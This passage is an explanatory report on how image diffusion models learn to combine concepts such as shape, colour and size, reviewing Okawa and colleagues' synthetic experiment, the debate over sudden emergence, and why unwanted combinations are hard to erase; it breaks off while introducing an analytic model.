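# How image diffusion models learn to combine concepts, and why combinations are hard to remove

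## Diffusion models, concepts and combinations

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces an image by gradually removing noise from a field of random numbers. Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, works this way. Developers train such a model on a large collection of captioned images, and users then type a prompt to get a new image.

Some of those pictures combine things that rarely or never occur together in the training images. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, prompted Stable Diffusion v2.1 for animals in various colours. The model did well with lizards and goldfish, but with pandas it tended to tint the background or the lighting instead of the animal. Okawa and colleagues suspect that the training images showed pandas in only one colour scheme, but this is hard to check for a model of that size.

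### Training and generation

The standard training recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. One training step goes like this:

1. Take an image $x_0$ from the training data, together with its caption or label $c$.
2. Pick a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and $T$. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$.
3. Draw an array of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image and mix the two: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a preset schedule. It is close to 1 for small $t$, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at $t = T$, where almost nothing of it remains.
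4. Give the network $x_t$, $t$ and $c$, and let it predict the noise.
5. Adjust the network's weights to make the squared error of that prediction smaller.

Over many steps this minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c),\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ is its prediction, and $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added. The squared double bars sum the squared differences over all pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random noise levels, training images and draws of noise. Ho and colleagues trained without $c$, which conditional models add. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, because given $x_t$ and $\epsilon$, we can solve the mixing formula for $x_0$.

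This loss measures only the network's errors on noised training images. It has no term for shapes, colours or combinations, so how the network handles a request absent from the data is a by-product of how it learned to fit the data.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one update for $t = T, \ldots, 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

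At each step, the network predicts the noise. The update subtracts a small part of this prediction, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$ (none at the last step). Each step has its own factor $\alpha_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$. Different starting noise leads to a different picture for the same prompt. Later samplers need far fewer than 1000 steps, often around 50. Stable Diffusion also reduces computation by running this procedure on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

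### Telling the model what to draw

The input $c$ is the conditioning. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, which enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). For each patch of the image, a cross-attention layer computes how strongly each word should influence that patch and mixes in the words' vectors accordingly.

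Controlled experiments often don't use text prompts. Okawa and colleagues instead condition the model on a short list of values, so that 000 requests a large red circle. They do this because when a text-to-image model gets a prompt wrong, the cause may be a text encoder that doesn't clearly separate two concepts, and using a list rules out that cause.

Most text-to-image systems also strengthen the conditioning during generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the usual method. During training, the condition is now and then swapped at random for an empty one, so a single network comes to make predictions both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler combines the two:

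$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

With $w = 1$ this is just the conditional prediction. A larger $w$ pushes the picture further in the direction that the prompt adds.

### Layout first, detail last

Different denoising steps contribute different features to the image. Ho and colleagues computed the network's estimate of the finished image as denoising progressed, and found that large-scale features appeared first and details last.

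*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues, 2023) tested this order by changing the prompt during generation. Stable Diffusion started with a prompt for two balls in a street, then switched to pyramids for the middle steps and "fluffies" for the last ones. The result was two fluffy pyramids in the original street scene. The evidence on layout is slightly weaker because the part of cross-attention that governs where things go used the original prompt throughout, which would help to preserve the layout anyway. A cruder test in *AID* (2024) also supports this order. When the prompt was "dog" for the first 5 of 25 steps and "car" for the rest, the picture still showed a dog.

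*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses spatial frequency to explain why overall shape appears before texture. Shape is in the low frequencies of an image (slow changes across the picture), and texture is in the high ones. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all of them. Added noise therefore hides texture quickly and shape only near the end, so the reverse process recovers shape first. Yi and colleagues also found that the prompt has most of its effect in the early steps of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Dropping it for the later steps barely changed the images and sped up generation by about a quarter.

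*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports an early, stable layout in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, and *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) places object identity in the early steps and texture, colour and contours in the late ones. So when a model generates a "blue triangle", the triangle probably settles before the exact blue does. This order within the generation of one image is separate from the order in which a network acquires abilities during training. An ability that a network acquires late in training may well concern something that settles early in generation.

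### Concepts and combinations

In this report, a concept is a property of an image that can vary independently, such as shape, colour, size, subject or style. Each concept has values, such as red and blue for colour, or circle and triangle for shape. A combination is two or more values required in the same image, and a concept class is the set of all images that share a given combination. The class "blue triangle" contains blue triangles at every position, because the combination doesn't specify position.

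A model trained on images of red circles, red triangles and blue circles has examples of blue shapes and of triangles, but none of a blue triangle. If it correctly draws a blue triangle when prompted, it shows compositional generalization.

The training data don't guarantee this outcome. A network could store the three classes separately, fit the data, and still produce a blue circle, a red triangle or a smear when asked for a blue triangle. It could also learn what Okawa and colleagues call a capability, a way of setting one concept to a desired value whatever the others are. It could then make triangles blue even though blue occurred only on circles in training. Both networks can have low training loss, so telling them apart requires asking for the blue triangle.

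Okawa and colleagues also count how far a request lies from the training data. Concept distance is the number of values in which two classes differ, and for an unseen class what counts is the distance to the nearest training class. The blue triangle is at distance 1, since changing the colour of a red triangle is enough. With size as a third concept, and training images that include small circles but only large triangles and large blue shapes, a small blue triangle can be at distance 2. (Their "concept graph" is a map of classes with links between those at distance 1.)

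### Unseen combinations and unseen values

A request for a green triangle would be a different test, because no training image contains green and rearranging familiar values cannot produce it. People often call both cases "out of distribution", but the results differ so much that using one term for both hides the main point.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, distinguish between values that fall between the trained ones and values outside the trained range. They trained small models from scratch on 64 by 64 pixel images of simple shapes. In one experiment, the training images showed circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The model was always right on those radii. It was right 96.8% of the time on radii in between, such as 12.5 pixels, but only 51.5% of the time on radii outside the range. It could generalize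 to about 4 pixels above the range and 2 pixels below it, and larger training sets of up to 80,000 images didn't extend these limits.

The comparison is sharpest when one model faces both kinds of request. Sethi and colleagues trained models on position and size together, with three quarters of all possible pairings in the training data, and scored the two concepts separately:

| Request | Position correct | Size correct |
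|---|---|---|
| Both values familiar, pairing unseen | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Size outside the training range | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| Position outside the training range | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Both outside | 1.1% | 2.8% |

These models handled new pairings of familiar values almost perfectly but mostly failed on new values. In the third row, they also got familiar sizes wrong when the position was outside its training range, so a failure on one concept can spread to another. The models trained on a large share of the pairings (three quarters) and are tiny by commercial standards (about 22 million parameters), so the near-perfect results in the first row are not a reliable guide to how large systems would perform.

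Sethi and colleagues point out that benchmarks for pre-trained models cannot separate generalization from retrieval when the training data are hidden. The lizard and goldfish examples have this problem because brightly coloured lizards exist, and photographs of them may have been in the training set. This is why so much of the evidence comes from experiments with coloured shapes.

### Deciding whether a picture is right

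Every accuracy figure depends on how the generated images are scored. One common method uses probes, which are classifiers that each check for a single concept value. Okawa and colleagues used three, for shape, colour and size, and multiplied the probabilities that the probes gave to the requested values. With two values per concept, guessing gives 0.5 on each probe and about 0.125 on the product. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) instead counts an image as correct if the requested value gets the highest probability on every concept. An image whose requested values each get a probability of 0.6 on three probes counts as correct under this rule but scores 0.216 under the product, which is why the 2025 paper includes a check that probe decisions were rarely borderline.

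The weakness of Okawa and colleagues' probes is that they are trained on the diffusion model's training images. If blue occurs only on circles there, a colour probe may treat roundness as a sign of blue, and then misjudge the blue triangles that the experiment is about. Classifiers for photographs also make mistakes. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that NudeNet, a nudity detector, often flagged censored or non-explicit images, and they replaced it with a vision-language model as judge.

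Free text has no short list of values to train probes on, so researchers often use the CLIP score instead. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that maps a picture and a matching caption to similar vectors. The score is the similarity between the generated image's vector and the prompt's vector. Because the score is a single number for the whole prompt, a red triangle can get partial credit for "blue triangle", and researchers can't tell from the score which concept is wrong. The score is also somewhat circular for Stable Diffusion, which typically uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts. If that encoder gives two different prompts similar vectors, the score may not distinguish them well either.

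Human judges can assess images for any prompt and would notice a smear that a classifier accepts. But they are slow, and a study that follows a model through training needs new judgements at every checkpoint. Okawa and colleagues used probes to avoid relying on human judges. Preference ratings can also favour an attractive picture in the wrong colour over a plain one in the right colour.

Sethi and colleagues measure the image directly instead of using any of the three judges. To score size, they separate the shape from the background and accept the image if the shape overlaps the correct circle by at least 90%. This is about as objective as scoring can be, but it requires plain shapes on plain backgrounds, and even then two touching objects can be counted as one.

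### Harmless parts and an unwanted whole

A company may well not want its model to produce pictures of children drinking wine, even though pictures of children and pictures of people drinking wine are harmless on their own.

If the company deletes every picture of a child drinking wine from the training data, the remaining pictures will still include children drinking juice and adults drinking wine. Like the model trained on red triangles and blue circles, this model can produce the missing combination if it generalizes compositionally. Deleting all pictures of children or all pictures of wine would be safer, but it would also remove many harmless pictures.

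Changing the model after training poses the same difficulty. Kim and Qi define the goal of concept erasure as making a model stop producing images typical of a concept, such as an artist's style, even when a prompt names it. When the target is a combination, such as children with wine, the model must also remain able to draw children and wine separately.

When in training does a model become able to produce combinations it was never shown? Can developers remove one combination while keeping the individual concepts intact? The answer to the first question affects how to test whether a combination has been removed. If the ability appears late in training, a developer who finds no images of children drinking wine in a half-trained model's output has learned very little about what the finished model can produce.

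## A synthetic task with shapes, colours and sizes

Okawa and colleagues built a task to watch this ability develop, and kept it small enough that they could list every possible request in advance. They liken it to an IQ test on their project page. Suppose a red circle is labelled 1A, a red triangle 2A and a blue circle 1B. A person can work out that the number stands for shape and the letter for colour, so 2B must be a blue triangle. The main experiment gives a diffusion model the same kind of puzzle, with size as a third property, and tracks when in training the model starts to get it right.

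### The concept graph

Okawa and colleagues call a property such as shape a concept variable, $v_i$, and write its value in image $x$ as $v_i(x)$. If variable $v_i$ has $k_i$ possible values, $n$ variables allow $k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_n$ combinations. For example, three shapes and three colours give nine combinations.

In this notation, a concept class fixes $p$ of the $n$ variables:

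$$C = (v_1 = c_1,\; v_2 = c_2,\; \ldots,\; v_p = c_p), \qquad p < n$$

The concept distance between two classes is

$$d(C, C') = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}[c_i \neq c'_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same.

With three concepts of two values each, the concept graph is a cube. Its corners are the eight classes, and each edge connects two classes that differ in exactly one value.

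This distance treats a change from red to blue as equal to a change from circle to triangle, although one may be much harder for a network than the other. Okawa and colleagues therefore offer it only as a "null model", a baseline to compare the results with.

### Four classes to train on, four to test

Each corner of the cube has a three-digit code. The first digit gives the shape (0 circle, 1 triangle), the second the size (0 large, 1 small) and the third the colour (0 red, 1 blue).

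| Code | Class | In the training data? | Distance to nearest training class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | large red circle | yes | 0 |
| 100 | large red triangle | yes | 0 |
| 010 | small red circle | yes | 0 |
| 001 | large blue circle | yes | 0 |
| 110 | small red triangle | no | 1 |
| 101 | large blue triangle | no | 1 |
| 011 | small blue circle | no | 1 |
| 111 | small blue triangle | no | 2 |

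One of the four training classes is the large red circle. The other three each differ from it in only one value, one in shape, one in size and one in colour. Okawa and colleagues describe four such classes as the minimum from which a model could learn to change all three concepts. Every test class requires at least two of the rarer values (triangle, small, blue), and no training image shows more than one of them.

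The original paper's codes are inconsistent. Its list of training classes uses 001 for a small blue circle, but a later experiment uses it for the large blue circle. The small blue circle cannot be a training class. If it replaced the small red circle in the training data, the small blue triangle would differ from a training class only in shape, and no class would be at distance 2.

Okawa and colleagues' released code also uses 000, 001, 100 and 010 as the training classes. It orders the digits as shape, colour, size, but swapping the last two digits leaves this set of four unchanged, so the experiment is the same.

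### Rebuilding the experiment

The procedure is short:

1. Render single circles and triangles on a blank background, at 28 by 28 pixels. Okawa and colleagues did this in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and trained on 5,000 images.
2. Train a U-Net to predict the noise, with the class code as the conditioning. A U-Net shrinks the image to coarser grids and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. This one has two shrinking and two expanding stages.
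3. After every epoch (one pass through 5,000 images), generate 50 images for each of the eight codes.
4. Run three probes on each image, for shape, size and colour. In the appendix's version of the score, an image counts as correct only if all three probes find the requested value.

Okawa and colleagues searched batch sizes from 32 to 256, 64 to 512 channels per layer, learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, and 100 to 400 denoising steps. The number of steps matters because, in the released code, the noise added per step rises linearly to 0.02 however many steps there are. With 400 steps, $\bar\alpha_T$ falls to roughly 0.02, so almost nothing of the image survives at the highest noise level. With 100 steps, it falls only to about 0.35, so training would never include anything close to the pure noise that generation starts from. A rebuild should probably stay near 400 steps. The script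 also reuses the learning rate as the starting value of the noise schedule, so changing one changes the other.

The three-digit code is a simplification of the network's actual input. In the released version, only shape is a category, while colour is given as three numbers (0.9, 0.1, 0.1 for red and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 for blue) and size as one. During training, these numbers are the stored colour and size of each image. At test time, each class has one fixed setting. A separate small network processes each concept. The script adds the three outputs and multiplies the U-Net's internal feature maps by the sum, whereas the paper describes concatenating the sum and the feature maps. Generation uses the conditional prediction without classifier-free guidance.

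The released script saves generated images only at every hundredth epoch and in the last five. The order of learning becomes visible within roughly the first 40 epochs, so anyone who wants to see it has to change the line that sets when images are saved.

The probes are linear classifiers. For each possible answer, a probe computes a weighted sum of the image's 2,352 pixel values (28 × 28 pixels in three colour channels), then picks the answer with the highest sum. The probes scored 100% on held-out images from the synthetic dataset. According to the paper, they were trained on the diffusion model's training images, so they could misjudge blue triangles, as described earlier. But the project page by Okawa and colleagues describes probes trained on both the training and the test classes, and the released probe script also loads all eight classes. If the published curves come from those probes,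 this weakness does not apply. Judged by eye, the average images in the appendix also match the probes' classifications.

### The order of learning

The model learned the four training classes first. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by epoch 4, even for codes absent from training, but colour took much longer. Up to about epoch 10, the model strongly favoured red whatever colour the code specified. Around epoch 20 it began to produce blue for the large blue triangle and the small blue circle, which are at distance 1. The small blue triangle, at distance 2, turned blue abruptly, but only around epoch 40. On the project page, Okawa and colleagues report 100% accuracy on the unseen classes at both distances by the end of training.

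When prompted for a small blue triangle at epoch 10, partway through training, the model drew something with roughly the right shape and size, but in red. Small red triangles were also absent from the training data, so the model was already combining "small" with "triangle" and only the colour was wrong.

The classes that contain blue allow a fairly clean test of whether this order depends on distance or on blue being hard to learn, because they all need the same colour. Okawa and colleagues tracked the colour probe alone and found that the model got blue right later for classes further from the training data. A general difficulty with blue would delay all these classes, but it wouldn't explain why the small blue triangle needed about twenty epochs more than the large blue triangle.

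Distance doesn't explain why colour came last, though. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to red being the majority colour, but that can't be the full explanation. Circle, large and red each occur in three of the four training classes, so each makes up 75% of the data if the classes are equally common. Yet the model stopped wrongly producing circles and large objects much sooner than it stopped wrongly producing red ones. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) traces the order of learning to a further factor, the "concept signal", which is roughly how strongly a change in one concept changes the training images.

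The experiment is small. Forty epochs are 200,000 image presentations, or roughly 800 to 6,300 weight updates, depending on the batch size. With 50 images per class, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. That is small compared with a rise from near zero to 100%, but small differences between neighbouring epochs are not worth interpreting. The cube also has only one class at distance 2, so the claim about order depends on one class being learned late.

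Okawa and colleagues conclude from the delay that stopping training once the training loss levels off may leave a model that still defaults to the majority value in unfamiliar combinations. They suggest that longer training could give fairer results for minority groups.

### Four concepts, no attention, and a mirrored cube

To test larger distances, Okawa and colleagues added a fourth concept, background colour (white or black), which brings the number of classes to 16. In the released configuration, the model trains on five of them: a base class and the four classes that differ from it in one value. Of the eleven unseen classes, six are at distance 1, four at distance 2 and one at distance 3. Accuracy again rose first at distance 1, then at distance 2, and then at distance 3.

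More generally, with $n$ two-valued concepts and this kind of training set, a class that differs from the base class in $k \geq 2$ values is at distance $k-1$, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such classes. Each new concept adds one class to the training set and doubles the total number of classes. With ten concepts, the model would train on 11 of 1,024 classes, and the furthest unseen class would be at distance 9. The experiments stop at four concepts, so they don't show whether the order, or the eventual success, would hold with ten.

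Okawa and colleagues also retrained the cube model without its global attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence each other. The order stayed the same, and the model again learned late and suddenly to colour the small triangle blue. Attention therefore does not produce the effect in this network.

The choice of base class mattered more. Okawa and colleagues flipped the cube along two of its axes separately, so that a different corner became the common starting point each time. If only concept distance mattered, this would change nothing, because a mirrored cube has the same distances. The model got every class right after one flip, but after the other it drew triangles when the code specified small circles, whether red or blue. This error is consistent with a training set in which small objects are always triangles, although the paper identifies the flip only by its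 direction in a diagram. In the original training set, small objects are always circles, yet the model learned to draw small triangles.

So the network can apparently separate "small" from "circle" but not "small" from "triangle", at least with this training. Okawa and colleagues describe a bias towards triangles for small objects. This seriously qualifies the claim of perfect generalization, because success depended on which three values were the common ones, and no one could have predicted the failure from the graph alone. Training sets whose classes are not all neighbours of one base class can produce the same error, and in the ICML version of their paper, Okawa and colleagues name correlated concepts as a main source of difficulty.

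### The same test on faces

Coloured shapes are very different from photographs, so Okawa and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 images from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes. They reduced the images to 48 by 48 pixels and used gender, smiling and hair colour as the three concepts. (The main text gives the hair colours as black and blonde, the appendix as black and brown.) They replaced the linear probes with a small convolutional network for each concept.

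The order partly held. Accuracy began to rise for classes at distance 1 and then for the class at distance 2. The exception was class 011, which is at distance 1 but whose accuracy rose before that of the classes in the training data. If the codes follow the order in which the paper lists the values, this class is women who aren't smiling and have blonde (or brown) hair.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the exception to the data containing more women than men. The curve for generating women's faces levelled off sooner than the one for men's. This could explain why an unseen class of women came before the unseen classes of men. It is a weaker explanation for why that class came before the training classes because, if the design matches the cube, three of the four training classes are also women, and the model had examples of those. The classifiers may be part of the reason. Where blonde hair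 occurs mostly on women, a classifier can use one as evidence for the other, so images with both would score well early.

The accuracies also stayed below 100% for some classes, which Okawa and colleagues put down to limited training time. Classifier errors limit the scores too. On real photographs, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for gender, 86% for expression and 95% for hair colour. If their errors are independent, all three are right on only about 78% of real photographs, so even a perfect generator could score around 78%. The faces test is best read as weak support for the order by distance, since the early and late classes separate on real images, but with one clear exception among only eight classes.

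### Codes instead of prompts

Codes rule out the text encoder as a cause of errors, so a wrong colour in the cube experiment must come from what the denoising network learned from the data. Codes also let the experimenter know for certain which combinations are new. With captioned images from the web, the experimenter would have to search for every paraphrase of "small blue triangle", and the phrase may still appear in the separate data used to train the text encoder.

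The drawback of this setup is that it does the hardest part of the puzzle for the model. In the IQ test, a person has to discover that the number stands for shape and the letter for colour. In the released code by Okawa and colleagues, colour, size and shape each have a separate input with its own small network, so the division into three attributes is built in. The model still has to learn how each input changes an image, and to keep applying this when the other inputs take unfamiliar values. A sentence does not separate the attributes in this way. The codes also always give all three values correctly, whereas a web caption may mention the animal and omit its colour.

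Each picture also contains only one object, so success in the cube is no evidence that a model can attach the right colour to the right shape when a prompt asks for two objects, such as a blue triangle beside a red circle.

Okawa and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion has trouble recolouring pandas because it was trained on pandas with a single colour scheme. But the cube model learned to make blue triangles even though all the triangles in its training data were red. Training on a single colour scheme may therefore delay recolouring without preventing it, so something else probably also makes pandas hard to recolour. Perhaps the model treats the black and white pattern as part of what makes a panda, or perhaps the text encoder ties the colours to the animal. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included neither natural patterns nor text.

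Okawa and colleagues compare their synthetic task to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists use to develop hypotheses before testing them on larger brains, and they caution against applying their observations directly to large generative models. The figures of 20 and 40 epochs are therefore specific to this network and dataset. For larger models, they suggest measuring concept distance and the frequency of each concept. They also hypothesise that, in large networks generally, some of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow occur because a task needs several separate abilities at once.

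## Why combined abilities appear suddenly

To draw a small blue triangle, a model has to get size, colour and shape right in the same image. Okawa and colleagues think this requirement makes the ability appear abruptly. Their hypothesis, multiplicative emergence, is that success on a combination depends on the product of the model's progress on each concept. If the model lags on one concept, the product stays near zero until that concept catches up, then rises sharply. Some of this effect comes simply from how success is scored.

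### Adding scores and multiplying them

Suppose probes find the right shape and size in every image a model generates for "small blue triangle", but the right colour in only half of them. The average of the three accuracies is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. Their product is 0.5, which is also the share of images that show a small blue triangle. If the colour is never right, the average is still about 0.67, while the product is 0. The cube model was roughly in this state at epoch 10, when it drew small triangles in red.

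Okawa and colleagues plotted both scores for this class over training. The average rises fairly smoothly, while the product stays low for a long time and then jumps. They call the average deceptive because it suggests steady progress towards a picture the model can't yet generate.

Multiplication also gives more weight to late progress. If all three accuracies rise together from 0.5 to 0.8, their product rises from 0.125 to 0.51. The rise from 0.8 to 1 adds another 0.49, so the last fifth of the scale accounts for about half of the final score.

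The appendix's version of the score counts fully correct images. Their share equals the product of the separate accuracies only if errors in one concept are unrelated to errors in the others. With three accuracies of 0.8, the product is 0.51, but the share can be anything from 0.4, if no image has more than one error, to 0.8, if the errors always fall on the same images. Whether the errors are related hardly matters for the small blue triangle, because shape and size were almost always right by the time the colour changed, but it does matter for the broader claim that abilities combine by multiplication.

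### A toy model

How long would a network need to acquire several abilities? Okawa and colleagues answer this with a toy model that contains no images and no network. A combination requires $n$ "atomic" abilities. At every training step, the model learns each ability it still lacks with probability $p$, as if by tossing a biased coin, and it never forgets one. The formula follows in a few lines:

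1. The chance that a particular ability is still missing after $t$ steps is $(1-p)^t$.
2. The chance that the model has it by then is therefore $1-(1-p)^t$.
3. If the coin tosses are independent, the chance that the model has all $n$ abilities is

$$P_n(t) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

4. To find when this reaches a threshold $P^*$, take the $n$-th root of both sides, isolate $(1-p)^t$ and take logarithms:

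$$t^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

The outer brackets mean rounding up to a whole step.

With $p = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.9, learning one ability takes 45 steps, two take 58, four take 72 and eight take 85. Each doubling of $n$ adds 13 or 14 steps. The time grows with the logarithm of $n$, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Ten concepts with two values each allow 1,024 combinations, but the toy model has a 90% chance of having learned all ten abilities by step 89, about twice the time it needs for one. Okawa and colleagues therefore expect an "explosion of capabilities" in a model that trains for long enough.

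They also describe the curves as much sharper for larger $n$. Whether that is true depends on what "sharp" means. The figures in the table are calculated from the formula, using the same $p$ and unrounded times, and don't appear in the paper.

| Abilities needed | Steps to reach 10% | Steps to reach 90% | Length of the rise | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 44.9 | 42.8 | 21.9 |
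| 2 | 7.4 | 57.9 | 50.5 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 27.0 | 84.5 | 57.5 | 3.1 |

The rise takes more steps as abilities are added, from about 43 for one ability to about 58 for eight, and its length levels off near 60. But the rise becomes shorter relative to the wait before it. At step 10, the model has a given ability with 40% probability, but all eight with a probability of only 0.07%. The curve for eight abilities therefore stays nearly flat for a long time, which makes the climb that follows look sudden. Even at its steepest, this curve gains only about 2 percentage points per step, whereas the curve for one ability gains 5 points in the first step.

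The toy model therefore produces emergence in the sense of a late rise that is fast compared with what came before, but not a jump.

The toy curve and the experimental one also measure different things. $P_n(t)$ is a probability across many imagined training runs. In any single run of the toy model, success on the combination switches from 0 to 1 in one step, even when it needs only one ability. The experimental curve shows the share of correct images at each point in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that an average over runs can mislead. Its experiments trained many small networks on addition from different random seeds and tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. At many model sizes, the results fell into a good cluster and a poor one, so a plot of ability against size could look either smooth or sudden depending on the seeds. An average over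 those runs would fall between the two clusters and wouldn't describe a typical network.

### Is the jump only in the score?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a score can make steady progress look sudden. They criticize claims about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Okawa and colleagues track training time rather than model size, but the objection applies equally well.

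If a language model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability $q$, the whole answer is right with probability $q^5$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the accuracy on whole answers goes through 0.03, 0.08, 0.17, 0.33, 0.59 and 1. The expected number of wrong digits, $5(1-q)$, falls evenly from 2.5 to 0 over the same steps. Scoring whole answers therefore makes a steady improvement look like a jump near the end.

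Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On multiplication and addition problems, the sudden gains with model size became smooth when they counted wrong tokens (the units of text that a language model produces) instead of requiring a perfect answer. On a larger test set, small models that had seemed to score zero scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. Finally, they created a jump on purpose by taking networks whose recognition of handwritten characters improved steadily with size and scoring them only on getting several characters right in a row.

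The product score for the small blue triangle has this form, and Okawa and colleagues cite the mirage paper as concurrent work with a similar claim. The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree on which score is misleading. The product score is better for someone who wants a picture, because a small red triangle doesn't satisfy a request for a small blue one, even though two of its three attributes are correct. It is also better for a company that wants to know whether its model can draw children drinking wine. The separate accuracies are more useful for forecasting because they rise while the product still looks flat.

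Test size also matters in the cube experiment, which used batches of 50 images. If a model drew the combination correctly once in every 100 attempts, about 60% of batches would contain no correct image. A score of zero early in training is therefore weak evidence that the model can't draw the combination at all.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probability of each answer. All three measures improved sharply once the training loss fell below a certain value. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that the jumps disappear and points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. Schaeffer and colleagues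 say only that some published jumps are artefacts, which is compatible with these results.

A continuous score can also be misleading. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 + 11. Counting wrong digits rates the answers 22 and 11 equally, because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer to 21. Averaging probes has the same weakness. A small red triangle and a large blue triangle both score 0.67 as attempts at a small blue triangle, even if the network is much closer to correcting one mistake than the other.

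### One late concept can produce the whole jump

In the cube experiment, there is a jump even without multiplication, because the colour accuracy for the small blue triangle rose late and quickly by itself, when shape and size were already right. With those two accuracies at 1 and colour accuracy at $c$, the product is $1 \times 1 \times c = c$, so the combined score rises suddenly because colour accuracy does.

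This weakens both the mirage objection and the multiplicative explanation. Multiplication explains why good shapes and sizes didn't raise the combined score while the colour was wrong, but not why the colour changed so fast. Okawa and colleagues describe the result similarly on their project page, saying that accuracy starts to rise after the model learns the hardest concept.

The toy model gives the same answer if the abilities differ in difficulty. If the model learns two abilities with probability 0.05 each per step and a third with probability 0.01, it needs 230 steps to have all three with 90% probability, the same number as for the slow one alone. If all three had a probability of 0.05, it would need 66 steps. When one ability is much harder to learn than the others, the number of abilities has little effect on the total time.

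The slowest concept to learn differs between combinations. Okawa and colleagues found that colour delayed all three unseen blue classes, but shape delayed the small red triangle. This supports the idea that a model can't produce a combination until it has learned the slowest concept in it. It doesn't test whether partly learned abilities combine multiplicatively, because that would require at least two of them to be unreliable at the same time.

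The sudden change in the colour curve could still be an artifact of the probe. The probe classifies each shape as either red or blue, so if the triangles drifted slowly from red through purple to blue, its output would flip somewhere in the middle. Okawa and colleagues point to the generated images, where the change to blue also looks abrupt. Measuring the average colour of the shape at each epoch would be a better test than either the probe or visual inspection.

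The results for the other blue classes are a bigger problem for the toy model, in which an ability works in every combination as soon as the model has it. Small triangles turned blue about twenty epochs after large triangles and small circles did. If "make it blue" were a single ability, all three should have turned blue together. At epoch 20, the network had apparently learned to make only some things blue.

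Okawa and colleagues get around this by using $n$ for both concept distance and the number of abilities. These are different quantities, since a small blue triangle requires three concept values but is at distance 2. Even with $n$ read as distance, the toy model underestimates the delay. Going from $n = 1$ to $n = 2$ makes the model's wait about 1.3 times as long at a threshold of 90%, or 1.8 times at 50%, while the wait in the experiment roughly doubled. This comparison is very rough because only one class is at distance 2, but the toy model doesn't explain the timing in any case.

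### Abilities that affect one another

Okawa and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model assumes independent learning and no forgetting. Both assumptions look doubtful in the light of later work.

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) reduced the cube task to a problem they could analyse mathematically. They replaced each concept with a cloud of points along its own axis and trained a network to copy its input. The distance $\mu_k$ of cloud $k$ from the origin represents how strongly the concept changes an image, and the cloud's spread $\sigma_k$ represents how varied the examples are. The test point lies where all the concepts combine, and no training cloud is centred there.

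For the simplest linear network and $s$ clouds, one number per concept sets the pace:

$$a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

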